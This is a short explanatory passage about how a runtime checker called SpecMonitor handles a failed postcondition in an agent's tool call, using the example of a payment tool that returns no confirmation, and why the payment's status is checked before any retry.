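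A failed postcondition is harder to handle than a failed precondition because the action has already happened. SpecMonitor responds by aborting the run. Suppose a payment tool should return a confirmation number but returns nothing. Aborting prevents further mistakes, but nobody knows yet whether the payment went through. The agent, or whoever takes over, should check with the bank before doing anything else, because if the payment is still pending, a retry could send the money twice.
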